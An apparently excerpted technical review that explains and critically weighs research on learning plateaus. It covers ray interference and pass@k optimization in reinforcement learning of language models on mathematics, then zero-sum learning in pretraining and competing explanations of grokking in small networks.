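When researchers use reinforcement learning to train a language model on mathematics, the model typically writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

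Pass@1 is p. With p = 0.05, pass@8 is 34 per cent. At large k, pass@k measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, which researchers call its coverage.

GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average for its group. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.125. The correct attempt is 0.875 above average and the others are 0.125 below, so the update makes the correct solution more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average of zero, and the gradient from that problem is zero. When each attempt has a probability of success p = 0.01, all eight fail 92 per cent of the time.

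Missing rewards are therefore evidence of coupling but not of interference. To test for interference, researchers have to compare training on hard problems alone with training on the same problems alongside others.

### Hard problems with and without easy ones

*POPE* makes this comparison. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on 256 hard mathematics problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts. They also collected 256 easy problems, which the model solved about 30 per cent of the time.

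The hard problems were not quite impossible. When the researchers evaluated the original model again, it solved them in 0.57 per cent of attempts. A problem with that success rate has almost an even chance of producing 128 failures in a row. Training on the hard problems alone could therefore make progress, because the model occasionally found a correct solution. Success rates on the hard problems were:

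| Training set | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6 per cent | 7.4 per cent |
| Hard problems only | 13.6 per cent | 32.9 per cent |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones | 8.2 per cent | 23.8 per cent |
| Hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 per cent | 25.1 per cent |

Adding 256 easy problems reduced pass@1 on the hard set by 39 per cent, and adding about 1,000 reduced it by 83 per cent. Pass@16, however, was slightly higher with the larger set of easy problems. The model still solved about as many hard problems at least once in 16 attempts, but much less reliably.

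The researchers attribute the difference to ray interference. They also trained the model on a single hard problem, both alone and paired with one easy problem. With the hard problem alone, the reward stayed at zero until the model happened to succeed, after which it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. Adding a related easy problem, chosen for its similar text, had a milder effect. The researchers state in one place that the related problem slightly accelerated learning and in another that training with it took many more steps than training on the hard problem alone.

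### Competition or fewer attempts

The mixtures may also have given the model less practice on hard problems. The listed settings are 1,000 training steps with a batch size of 32 and eight attempts per problem. If each batch contained 32 problems drawn evenly from the training set, each hard problem came up about 125 times when the model trained only on hard problems, about 62 times in the equal mixture and about 25 times in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems. Unless the researchers compensated for this, the mixtures reduced training on hard problems as well as adding competition.

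Coupling makes dilution more harmful. An on-policy learner with two buttons and a low initial success rate p takes time of about 1/p to learn. If it practises half as often, it needs twice as many training steps, so the lowest initial success rate it can learn from in a run of fixed length roughly doubles. Success on hard problems could therefore fall sharply even if the gradients of easy and hard problems never conflicted.

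The shape of the learning curves is some evidence that dilution is not the only cause. With easy problems in the mixture, pass@32 on the hard set rose faster at first and then levelled off, while training on hard problems alone kept improving it. Halving the practice on hard problems should stretch the original curve, not make it rise faster and stop earlier.

The two easy problems in the smaller experiment provide better evidence. The model solved them about equally often before training, so if both took up the same share of practice, dilution cannot explain why the unrelated one slowed learning on the hard problem more than the related one did. But the related problem may have helped learning on the hard one, while the unrelated problem did no harm beyond taking up attempts. Distinguishing these effects requires comparing progress after equal numbers of attempts on the hard problem. The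 researchers plotted success against that number, but they use the plot mainly to show that their remedy reduces the attempts needed.

*POPE* is therefore good evidence that mixing easy and hard problems can slow progress on the hard ones, but weaker evidence that conflicting gradients are the cause. A direct test would measure the cosine between the gradients of easy and hard problems during the slowdown. The hard problems would have to be ones the model occasionally solves, because eight failed attempts give no gradient to compare.

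### Partial solutions as guidance

*POPE* addresses this by giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each hard problem, the researchers looked for the shortest opening that let the original model finish correctly at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening from the first quarter of the solution. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. The model wrote its own continuations, and training never rewarded it for reproducing the human-written opening.

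| Training set, with guidance | Pass@1 on hard problems, without help | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 15.5 per cent | 42.5 per cent |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones | 14.3 per cent | 38.9 per cent |
| Hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones | 14.0 per cent | 36.4 per cent |

Guidance raised pass@1 modestly when the model trained only on hard problems, but much more when it trained on mixtures of easy and hard problems. With guidance, adding about 1,000 easy problems reduced pass@1 by only 10 per cent.

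Ray interference predicts this result, because weakening the coupling should make competition less damaging. But dilution could also explain it. If guided attempts succeed more often, the model needs fewer of them to learn. Guidance also adds a second version of each hard problem, so with even sampling, the hard problems' share of practice in the equal mixture rises from half to two thirds. The result is therefore stronger evidence that guidance helps than that ray interference is the underlying cause.

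To solve problems without guidance, the model must also transfer what it learned with guidance. The researchers suggest that it often revisits earlier steps while solving a guided problem, and so practises reasoning it can also reach from the original question. They tested this by instructing it not to repeat or refer to the human part. Performance on guided problems improved, but pass@32 without guidance fell. This result is consistent with their explanation, though the change in instructions could have had other effects.

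### How optimizing pass@k can lower pass@1

Instead of changing the problems, researchers can change how much weight each one has. Differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p gives

weight = k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

The pass@k gradient for a problem is its pass@1 gradient multiplied by this weight, so the two gradients point in the same direction for any single problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can point in opposite directions across several problems.

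With k = 8, the weights are:

| Success rate p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.26 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 |

Problems the model rarely solves can then determine almost the entire update. If improving performance on them worsens performance on problems the model usually solves, pass@8 can rise while pass@1 falls.

The two-colour lamp task shows this in numbers. Suppose the agent presses the correct button 5 per cent of the time on red and 60 per cent of the time on green. The weights for pass@8 are 5.6 for red and 0.013 for green. Multiplying each gradient by its weight in the lamp equations gives these speeds, which Barakat and colleagues did not calculate:

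| Objective | Speed of red success rate | Speed of green success rate | Speed of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | −0.007 | +0.104 | +0.097 |
| Pass@8 | +0.025 | −0.062 | −0.037 |

The interference is the same in both rows, but changing the weights changes whether green or red improves. Training on pass@1 improves green at the expense of red, and training on pass@8 does the opposite.

Barakat and colleagues derive a general condition for the conflict. For each problem, they define an agreement score, which is the dot product of its gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. A negative score means that improving this problem tends to lower average pass@1. The two objectives conflict when

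average of (weight × agreement score) < 0

The unweighted average equals the squared length of the average gradient, so it can't be negative, but the weighted average can be if the hard problems have negative scores.

They measured these scores on competition mathematics problems, using gradients from only the last hidden layer of two language models. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared 86 problems that it solved less than 10 per cent of the time with 464 that it solved more than 85 per cent of the time. The hard problems had mostly negative scores and the easy ones mostly positive. Weighting changed the average from 0.0028 to −0.0011. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal.

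This is more direct evidence of interference than the learning curves in *POPE*, but the selection of problems may exaggerate the contrast. Barakat and colleagues left out problems of intermediate difficulty, which made up most of their original sample of 2,000. Easy problems also outnumbered hard ones by more than five to one, so they largely determined the average gradient that each problem was scored against.

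In a separate experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on pass@8 for 500 steps, using five random seeds. On 500 test problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent, while pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7 per cent, a small drop but consistent across seeds. The cosine similarity between the two objectives' gradients was slightly positive at the start, negative by step 125 and −0.25 at the end. A matching run trained on pass@1 would help show how much of the drop in pass@1 came from the change of objective.

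### Why extra weight did not open up hard problems

*POPE* also tried optimizing pass@k, but it did not help the model solve more hard problems. Increasing k made both pass@1 and pass@8 worse.

These results are compatible. The pass@8 weight is never greater than 8, and multiplying a gradient of zero by 8 still gives zero. In the two-button task with exact gradients, optimizing pass@8 reduces the time to get from a success rate of 0.001 to 0.1 from about 1,000 units to about 130, which is a large gain, but only in speed. Eight sampled attempts at a success rate of 0.001 will still all fail more than 99 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Barakat and colleagues, the average pass@8 was nearly 84 per cent, so their model could already solve most of the test problems occasionally.

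The way *POPE* calculates rewards for pass@k adds another difficulty. When some attempts succeed, the failed ones also receive some reward, to encourage variety. With eight attempts, one success and k = 4, the correct attempt gets 0.5 and each incorrect one gets about 0.21. With k = 8, one success gives all eight attempts the same reward, so subtracting the group average leaves no gradient, just as when every attempt fails. A poor result from this method therefore doesn't show that every way of optimizing pass@k would fail.

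### When training reduces coverage

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, examined how learning some problems affects a model's existing solutions to others. They trained three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they had each model write four solutions to each problem. During training, they tracked how each update changed the log-probability of the correct ones among these solutions, and counted a fall as negative interference.

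In the main experiment, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@256 dropped below its starting level after about 300 steps. The probability of the old correct solutions also fell, and later updates reduced it by more. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference tended to have larger drops in pass@128.

Coverage fell after training with GRPO in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. On Minerva, a collection of quantitative reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent, but its pass@256 fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent. The loss of coverage is real, but the measure of interference is less clear. A model can become less likely to write an old solution because it has found another correct one to the same problem, so the measure cannot distinguish losing an ability from changing how the model expresses it. It also differs from the measure Schaul and colleagues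 use, which is the cosine between gradients.

A change in how the Qwen models solved problems suggests a winner-take-all effect between strategies. The models began with two strategies, writing code and reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and on-policy learning reinforced it while gradually eliminating code. It reinforced ordinary language even on Minerva, where code had been more accurate at the start.

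Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a combination of interference and on-policy sampling, as in ray interference. But the average success rate in their main experiment did not plateau and then jump. Their results are better evidence that some abilities improve at the expense of others than that ray interference causes plateaus.

### Opposing gradients in pretraining

Supervised pretraining can show interference without the shortage of successes that on-policy learners face. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. In each run, the loss fell quickly until around step 5,000, when its decline abruptly slowed, which they call loss deceleration. On log-log axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines with a bend between them.

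They wanted to know whether predictions for individual tokens had stopped changing or whether gains on some tokens were cancelling losses on others. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i, they measure cancellation by

D = 1 − |sum of Δℓᵢ| / (sum of |Δℓᵢ|)

D is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely. For example, if the loss falls by 3 on one token and rises by 2 on another, D is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The average loss then changes by

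|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

where M is the average size of the changes on individual tokens.

During deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slowed improvement by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slowed it by a factor of 10. The gradients of individual tokens also became almost completely opposed. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning, because improving predictions for some tokens worsens predictions for others.

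The calculation shows where the slowdown appears but does not establish its cause. Suppose a sentence ends in "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half, with nothing in the text to indicate which. The best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5. Once the network has learned this, every "heads" pushes the probability one way and every "tails" pushes it back equally hard, so the opposition is complete even though the network has nothing more to learn. More generally, gradients always cancel at a minimum of the average loss, so some of the opposition may result from successful learning rather than hinder it.

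Larger models slowed down at a lower loss and improved faster afterwards. After deceleration, doubling the number of steps reduced the loss by about 0.9 per cent in the smallest model and 2.4 per cent in the 472-million-parameter one. The changes in loss also cancelled less in larger models. Mircea and colleagues suggest that extra parameters provide more directions in which a step can reduce the loss on many tokens at once. These results fit the idea that limited capacity contributes to interference, but model size also changes many other things.

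Zero-sum learning differs from ray interference because it lacks coupling. Every training example supplies the correct next token, even when the model gives it almost no probability. The loss also keeps falling, but more slowly, whereas ray interference predicts a plateau followed by faster improvement. These measurements also do not explain the sudden formation of induction heads or grammatical attention during pretraining.

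### What each remedy changes

The remedies differ in whether they weaken interference, coupling or both:

| Remedy | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second Atari network started at the plateau | Both | Large gain in many games |
| More capacity in one Atari network | Possibly interference | Little or no gain |
| Training without easy problems | Interference, and dilution | More reliable success on hard problems |
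| Partial solutions as guidance | Mainly coupling | More success on hard problems, especially in mixtures |
| Optimizing pass@k | The balance between easy and hard problems | Mixed, with no gain on the hardest problems |

Other attempts to weaken coupling were less successful. *POPE* tested rewarding the model for less predictable output, to help it find new solutions. The output became increasingly random, but the model did not solve more hard problems. *POPE* also tested training the model to imitate complete human solutions, which removes the dependence on its own successes. Pass@1 on the hard set was then only 2 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning on those problems. The paper suggests that imitation disrupted the model's own way of reasoning. Correct examples can therefore remove coupling and still be poor training data for a particular model.

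Removing easy problems also has a drawback. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model trained only on hard problems had a pass@1 of 49.6 per cent. Adding about 1,000 easy problems raised this to 61.9 per cent but lowered performance on the hard set. With guidance, the model kept most of the gain on the hard set and had a pass@1 of 62.0 per cent on AIME.

Nguyen and colleagues use a less drastic method called SELF. It trains only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong, so problems the model already solves stop competing for updates. It also penalizes the model for making the original model's solutions less likely. SELF had higher coverage than GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test, and higher coverage than the original model in nine. Its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's in most cases. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, the comparison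 does not show how much each contributes. SELF also cannot create a reward when every attempt at a problem fails.

A stronger test of ray interference in language models would compare training on hard problems alone with training on a mixture of easy and hard problems, each with and without guidance. Every hard problem would receive the same number of attempts in all four runs. If the unguided mixture made less progress on hard problems than the unguided run on hard problems alone, dilution could not be the reason. Ray interference would also predict negative cosines between the gradients of easy and hard problems, and a smaller gap in hard-problem progress between the two guided runs than between the two unguided ones.

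## Grokking, or generalization long after memorization

Unlike most of the plateaus described so far, the plateau in grokking occurs in a network that already does well on its training data. A training run shows grokking if it meets three conditions:

1. The network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples.
2. Its training accuracy reaches nearly 100 per cent while its test accuracy is still near chance, or at least far lower.
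3. Its test accuracy rises much later, although nobody has changed the data or the training method.

The rise is often sudden, but the definition requires only that it come late.

### The first experiments

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables that resemble multiplication tables. Each table combined pairs of symbols by a rule, such as addition or division modulo 97. Numbers modulo 97 wrap round after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. Division reverses multiplication, and 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1, so 1 divided by 2 is 49. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

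Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 entries in the division table and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000, after about 110,000 passes through the training set. The test loss rose for roughly the first 100,000 steps, which means the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers.

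The published curve for this best-known example of grokking looks like a jump partly because its horizontal axis is logarithmic. If the rise lasted from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000, it took up nine tenths of the run, so generalization came very late but not suddenly.

The delay depends strongly on the share of the table used for training. Power and colleagues varied this share between 25 and 30 per cent in a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. Each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent, so it was five to eight times as long at 25 per cent as at 30. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the training and test curves rose closer together. For one complicated rule, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of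 the table.

Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, helped most. It more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. But Power and colleagues left it out of the long training run on division to show how late generalization can begin.

### Addition on a circle

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out why. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For the numbers a and b, it works as follows:

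1. The embeddings represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values by the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and by a similar one for the sine.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

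A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when c equals a + b, or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For example, in addition modulo 5 with k = 1, each number stands for a multiple of 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network adds 216 and 288 degrees, which gives 504, or 144 after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle for 2, the correct answer.

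| Possible answer c | Angle 72° × (7 − c) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 360° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the answers poorly because the best wrong answer scores 0.998 out of 1. The network therefore added up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Different wrong answers score almost as high as the right one at each frequency. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but its total across all five frequencies, weighted equally, is only 1.4 out of a possible 5.

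Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, whereas removing all frequencies except these five lowered it by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the trained network adds in this way.

### Three stages beneath one jump

Once they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it existed at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures:

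- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circular method forms, even if memorized answers still dominate the full output.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are missing. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive the removal, so this loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circular method instead.

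The two measures divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit for circular addition formed during the long second stage, while both ordinary loss curves stayed flat. The sum of the squared weights fell during this stage and fell faster in the third, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

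The test loss can stay high after the circuit has formed because memorization produces confident wrong answers for unseen pairs. In a simplified picture, the circular method adds G to the score of the right answer, and memorization adds M to the score of a wrong one. If G is 8 and M is 12, the network answers wrongly, with a loss of about 4. If G rises steadily to 12 while M falls to 8, the loss declines to about 0.02, but the answer switches from wrong to right as soon as G exceeds M. If many pairs switch at about the same time, accuracy rises sharply. In the real network, the test loss dropped over about 4,600 epochs, or 11 per cent of the 40,000-epoch run.

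These measures depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures in this way and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures therefore show in retrospect that progress was gradual, but Nanda and colleagues could not have used them to predict when the test loss would drop.

### Competing circuits under weight decay

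Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the network should abandon memorized answers that already fit the training data. With weight decay, it minimizes

total loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × (sum of squared parameters)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce the cross-entropy by raising the scores of the right answers. This usually requires larger parameters, which the second term penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small parameters. If a generalizing circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

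For this to cause a delay, the network must also learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two ready-made tables of answers, one for each circuit. The test loss never fell when they made the generalizing table less efficient, and it fell straight away when the network learned both tables equally fast.

Efficiency depends on the amount of data. A rule covers new examples without larger parameters, but a memorizing circuit has to store each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule requires 30 units of squared parameters and memorization requires 0.02 units per example. Memorization is then more efficient than the rule below 1,500 examples and less efficient above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical data set size, and tested several predictions that follow from it.

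The first concerned how large the parameters had to be to reach given scores. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger parameters to reach the same scores when the data set was larger, but networks that used the circular method did not. However, the size needed varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

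The second prediction was that grokking is reversible. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full addition table until it was perfect, then continued on only part of the table. If that part was smaller than the critical size, the network went back to memorizing and its test accuracy collapsed, which they call ungrokking. With smaller data sets, final test accuracy fell from high to almost zero within a narrow range of sizes. The strength of the weight decay, λ, made almost no difference, as the theory predicts, because λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally.

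They also looked for runs near the critical dataset size in which both circuits survive. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83 per cent. This "semi-grokking" is weaker evidence for the theory, since it is consistent with the theory but does not follow from it.

Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. Networks usually forget when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed training examples. A theory in which the general solution is merely slow to learn does not explain why the network loses it.

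The account relies on weight decay, however, so it does not cover runs without it, such as the long division run. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. They also leave open why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the slow start. A network's features are the quantities it computes from its input before producing an answer. In lazy training, the network changes its output while its features stay almost fixed. Its output is then approximately

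f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where x is the input, w₀ the starting parameters and w the current ones. In rich training, the features themselves change.

Multiplying a network's output by a large number α makes training lazier. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, w, which starts at 1, and its output is α(w² − 1), with a target of 1. With α = 1, w has to grow to 1.41, which increases the slope of the output by 41 per cent. With α = 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the slope increases by half a per cent, so the straight-line approximation remains accurate.

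Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data with its initial features and learns better ones only later. This requires initial features that suit the task poorly and an intermediate amount of data, enough to reveal the rule but not so much that fitting the data already means generalizing.

In their main example, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to compute the square of a weighted sum of its inputs, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network's initial features favoured linear functions, and fitting the data that way at first raised the test loss. Later, the network's weights turned towards the input direction that determined the target, and the test loss fell.

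They also trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23, again without weight decay. It grokked while the overall size of its weights increased, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. Changing α alone could lengthen or remove the delay in the squared-sum task, in a network that recognized handwritten digits, and in the transformer from the study by Nanda and colleagues, which uses weight decay and a different loss and optimizer.

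Another test varied how well the answers suited the network's initial features. The network generalized at once when the fit was good and never did when it was bad. When the fit was intermediate, the network grokked, generalizing long after it had memorized the training data.

Large starting weights also make training lazier. This may explain the grokking that *Omnigrok* (2022) reports on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the set-up was slightly unusual and the effect was less dramatic than in arithmetic. The role of weight size is still disputed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that the correlation between weight size and grokking is widely observed but that the causal relationship is unclear.

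The change from lazy to rich training accounts for grokking without weight decay, and the experiments with α are good evidence that it controls the delay. But Kumar and colleagues do not derive how much data or time a network needs. Their theory also doesn't explain why deeper networks, or those trained with cross-entropy, often fail to generalize without weight decay.

### When the softmax rounds to one

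Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) address that last question in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They describe one process that delays generalization and another that can prevent it.

The first begins when every training answer is right. Scaling up all the scores then lowers the cross-entropy without changing any answer. If the right answer leads its only rival by 2, the loss is 0.127, and doubling the lead to 4 reduces the loss to 0.018. In many networks, enlarging all the weights by the same factor has this effect, so the gradient increasingly points along the weights. In the output layers that Prieto and colleagues examined, the cosine between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, so most of each step made the network more confident rather than improving its method.

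The second process is a rounding error. If m is the right answer's lead over all the others combined, softmax gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The loss becomes zero, and so does the gradient that would raise the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. On small data sets, it can stop learning before test accuracy starts to improve.

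They tested each process separately. Generalization continued for longer when they calculated the softmax with 64-bit numbers and stopped sooner with 16-bit numbers. They also replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, which they call StableMax. Networks that had only memorized now grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew.

To test the cause of the delay, they removed from each gradient the part that points along the current weights:

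new gradient = gradient − (θ · gradient / θ · θ) × θ

With this change, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorization. Making memorization harder had a similar effect. When each number was represented by a random 14-bit string instead of its own separate input, training and test accuracy rose together.

StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so either change could explain its success. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) tests the effect of rounding more cleanly by keeping the usual loss and rewriting the calculation to avoid the error. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, all five networks grokked sooner with the corrected version and reached 100 per cent accuracy, compared with averages of 94 per cent for the standard version and 97 for StableMax. Without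 weight decay, the accuracy of a standard network learning a² + b² modulo 97 fell from 61 to 23 per cent when it hit the rounding limit, while the corrected one kept improving to 85.

That fall came with a spike in the loss, known as a slingshot. Adam divides its steps by a measure of recent gradient size, which shrinks while rounding sets most gradients to zero. If a few examples then drop back below the limit, their gradients return, Adam divides them by a tiny number, and the parameters take a huge step. The networks still grokked when Barron and colleagues eliminated the spikes, although some researchers had suggested that slingshots cause grokking.

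Rounding therefore explains why some networks never generalize, but the delay also occurs when the arithmetic is accurate. Prieto and colleagues' explanation of the delay depends on the growth of the scores. It does not apply to the experiments by Kumar and colleagues that use squared-error loss, because scores that are too large raise that loss.

### How the explanations fit together

| Explanation | Source of the delay | Main test | Cases it leaves out |
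|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The efficient circuit is slow to learn | Ungrokking on a smaller data set | Grokking without weight decay |
| Lazy to rich training | The network first uses its initial features | Changing the output scale | Why deeper networks often need weight decay |
| Growing scores and rounding | Steps go into confidence, then rounding stops them | Removing the part of the gradient along the weights | The delay with squared error |

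In all three accounts, the network quickly finds a poor way to fit the training data, and something other than further fitting has to move it to a better one. The accounts could also be parts of one explanation. Lazy training would explain why the generalizing circuit develops slowly, and efficiency would explain why the network ends up relying on it. Weight decay would help by penalizing inefficient circuits and by limiting the growth of the scores. No experiment described here separates all these contributions in a single network.

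According to Prieto and colleagues, Mallinar and others showed in 2024 that grokking also occurs in models that are not neural networks and do not learn by gradient descent. This case may fall outside all three explanations, so those based on network weights or on the softmax may describe particular routes to grokking rather than a universal cause.

### Grokking as a physical phase transition

The share of data used for training is a better counterpart to temperature than the number of steps, because an experimenter can hold it fixed until the network settles. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) uses the share this way to interpret the experiments by Power and colleagues. The network eventually generalizes perfectly above a critical share of the data, but not below it. The paper suggests that this break in the final result underlies grokking and that delays are pronounced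 near the critical share. The abrupt loss of accuracy in ungrokking is consistent with this interpretation. Prieto and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Rubin and others that treats grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order transition.

These claims concern the state a network reaches after very long training, not the rise in test accuracy during a single run.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, makes a claim about the run itself. Physicists often test for a transition by repeating a measurement on systems of different sizes, and Wang does this with eight networks of between 81 and 2,001 parameters. A simulated process links the parameters in a random graph and lets unusually large gradients spill over to their neighbours, which can set off a cascade. The size of the largest cascade grows as

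largest cascade ∝ N^D

where N is the number of parameters. Before the networks learned the task, D was about 0.90, and afterwards it was about 1.20. A network with ten times as many parameters thus had cascades about 8 times as large before the transition and 16 times as large after it. Artificial gradients made of independent random numbers gave a D of 0.99, so the change seems to reflect correlations that arise in training.

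But the networks were learning XOR, the parity of two bits, which has only four possible inputs, and Wang used all four for both training and testing. The experiment therefore measures sudden learning of the training data, not delayed generalization. Wang regards this as an advantage because it isolates the behaviour of the gradients. The cascades also fed back into training and turned the gradients by about 30 degrees. Wang reports that the result holds without this feedback and in modular addition with a separate test set, but both checks come from a companion study that Wang lists only as submitted.

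Even if those checks hold, a change in D alone does not establish a phase transition in the strict sense. The transition would also have to take up a steadily smaller share of the run as the networks grow. But Wang describes D as evolving continuously, and the range of network sizes is small.

### Grokking and language models

Language model pretraining offers fewer opportunities for grokking than these experiments do. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because training loss and test loss then coincide. It could still occur for facts or patterns in text that a model sees many times. To show this, researchers would have to find that the model fitted the repeated text before it improved on new text that requires the same skill.

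Prieto and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lv and others as a sign that grokking extends to language. The paper studies how language models learn to copy from their context. A late improvement in copying is not enough by itself to show grokking, since the formation of induction heads can produce one on fresh data.

Two of the explanations may also apply less well at this scale. Barron and colleagues say that the extreme confidence that triggers rounding errors in their experiments is uncommon in standard large-scale training. Varma and colleagues expect language models to have many circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies, but their theory predicts a sharp transition only when circuits fall into two separate groups, one fast and inefficient and the other slow and efficient.

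### Comparison with abrupt learning and ray interference

| | Grokking | Abrupt learning | Ray interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A fixed set, used repeatedly | Fresh examples | The agent's own attempts |
| Training performance on the plateau | Nearly perfect | Still poor | Good on some parts, poor on others |
| What competes | Two solutions to the same task | Competition is not required | Parts of the objective |
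| What shortens the delay | More data, weight decay, a smaller output scale | Help with attention, repetition of relevant tokens | Separate networks, data from outside the current policy |

The same task can show either of the first two patterns, grokking or abrupt learning, depending on the amount of training data. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough of the addition table, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. The networks still took time to develop the circular method, but they could no longer fit the training data without it.

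The memorizing and generalizing circuits give the right answers on the same training examples, so the generalizing circuit can replace the memorizing one without making any part of the training objective worse. This differs from ray interference, where the other parts of the objective stall or get worse in a winner-take-all region, even though one circuit does grow at the expense of the other.

The cause of slow learning differs too. An on-policy agent lacks successes to learn from. A grokking network receives the correct answer to every training example, but it already gets those examples right, so the cross-entropy loss changes it little. New pairs from the addition table would reveal its mistakes. The agent in the lamp task already makes new attempts at every step, and more attempts would not remove its plateau.

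## Other sudden changes and how to tell the causes apart

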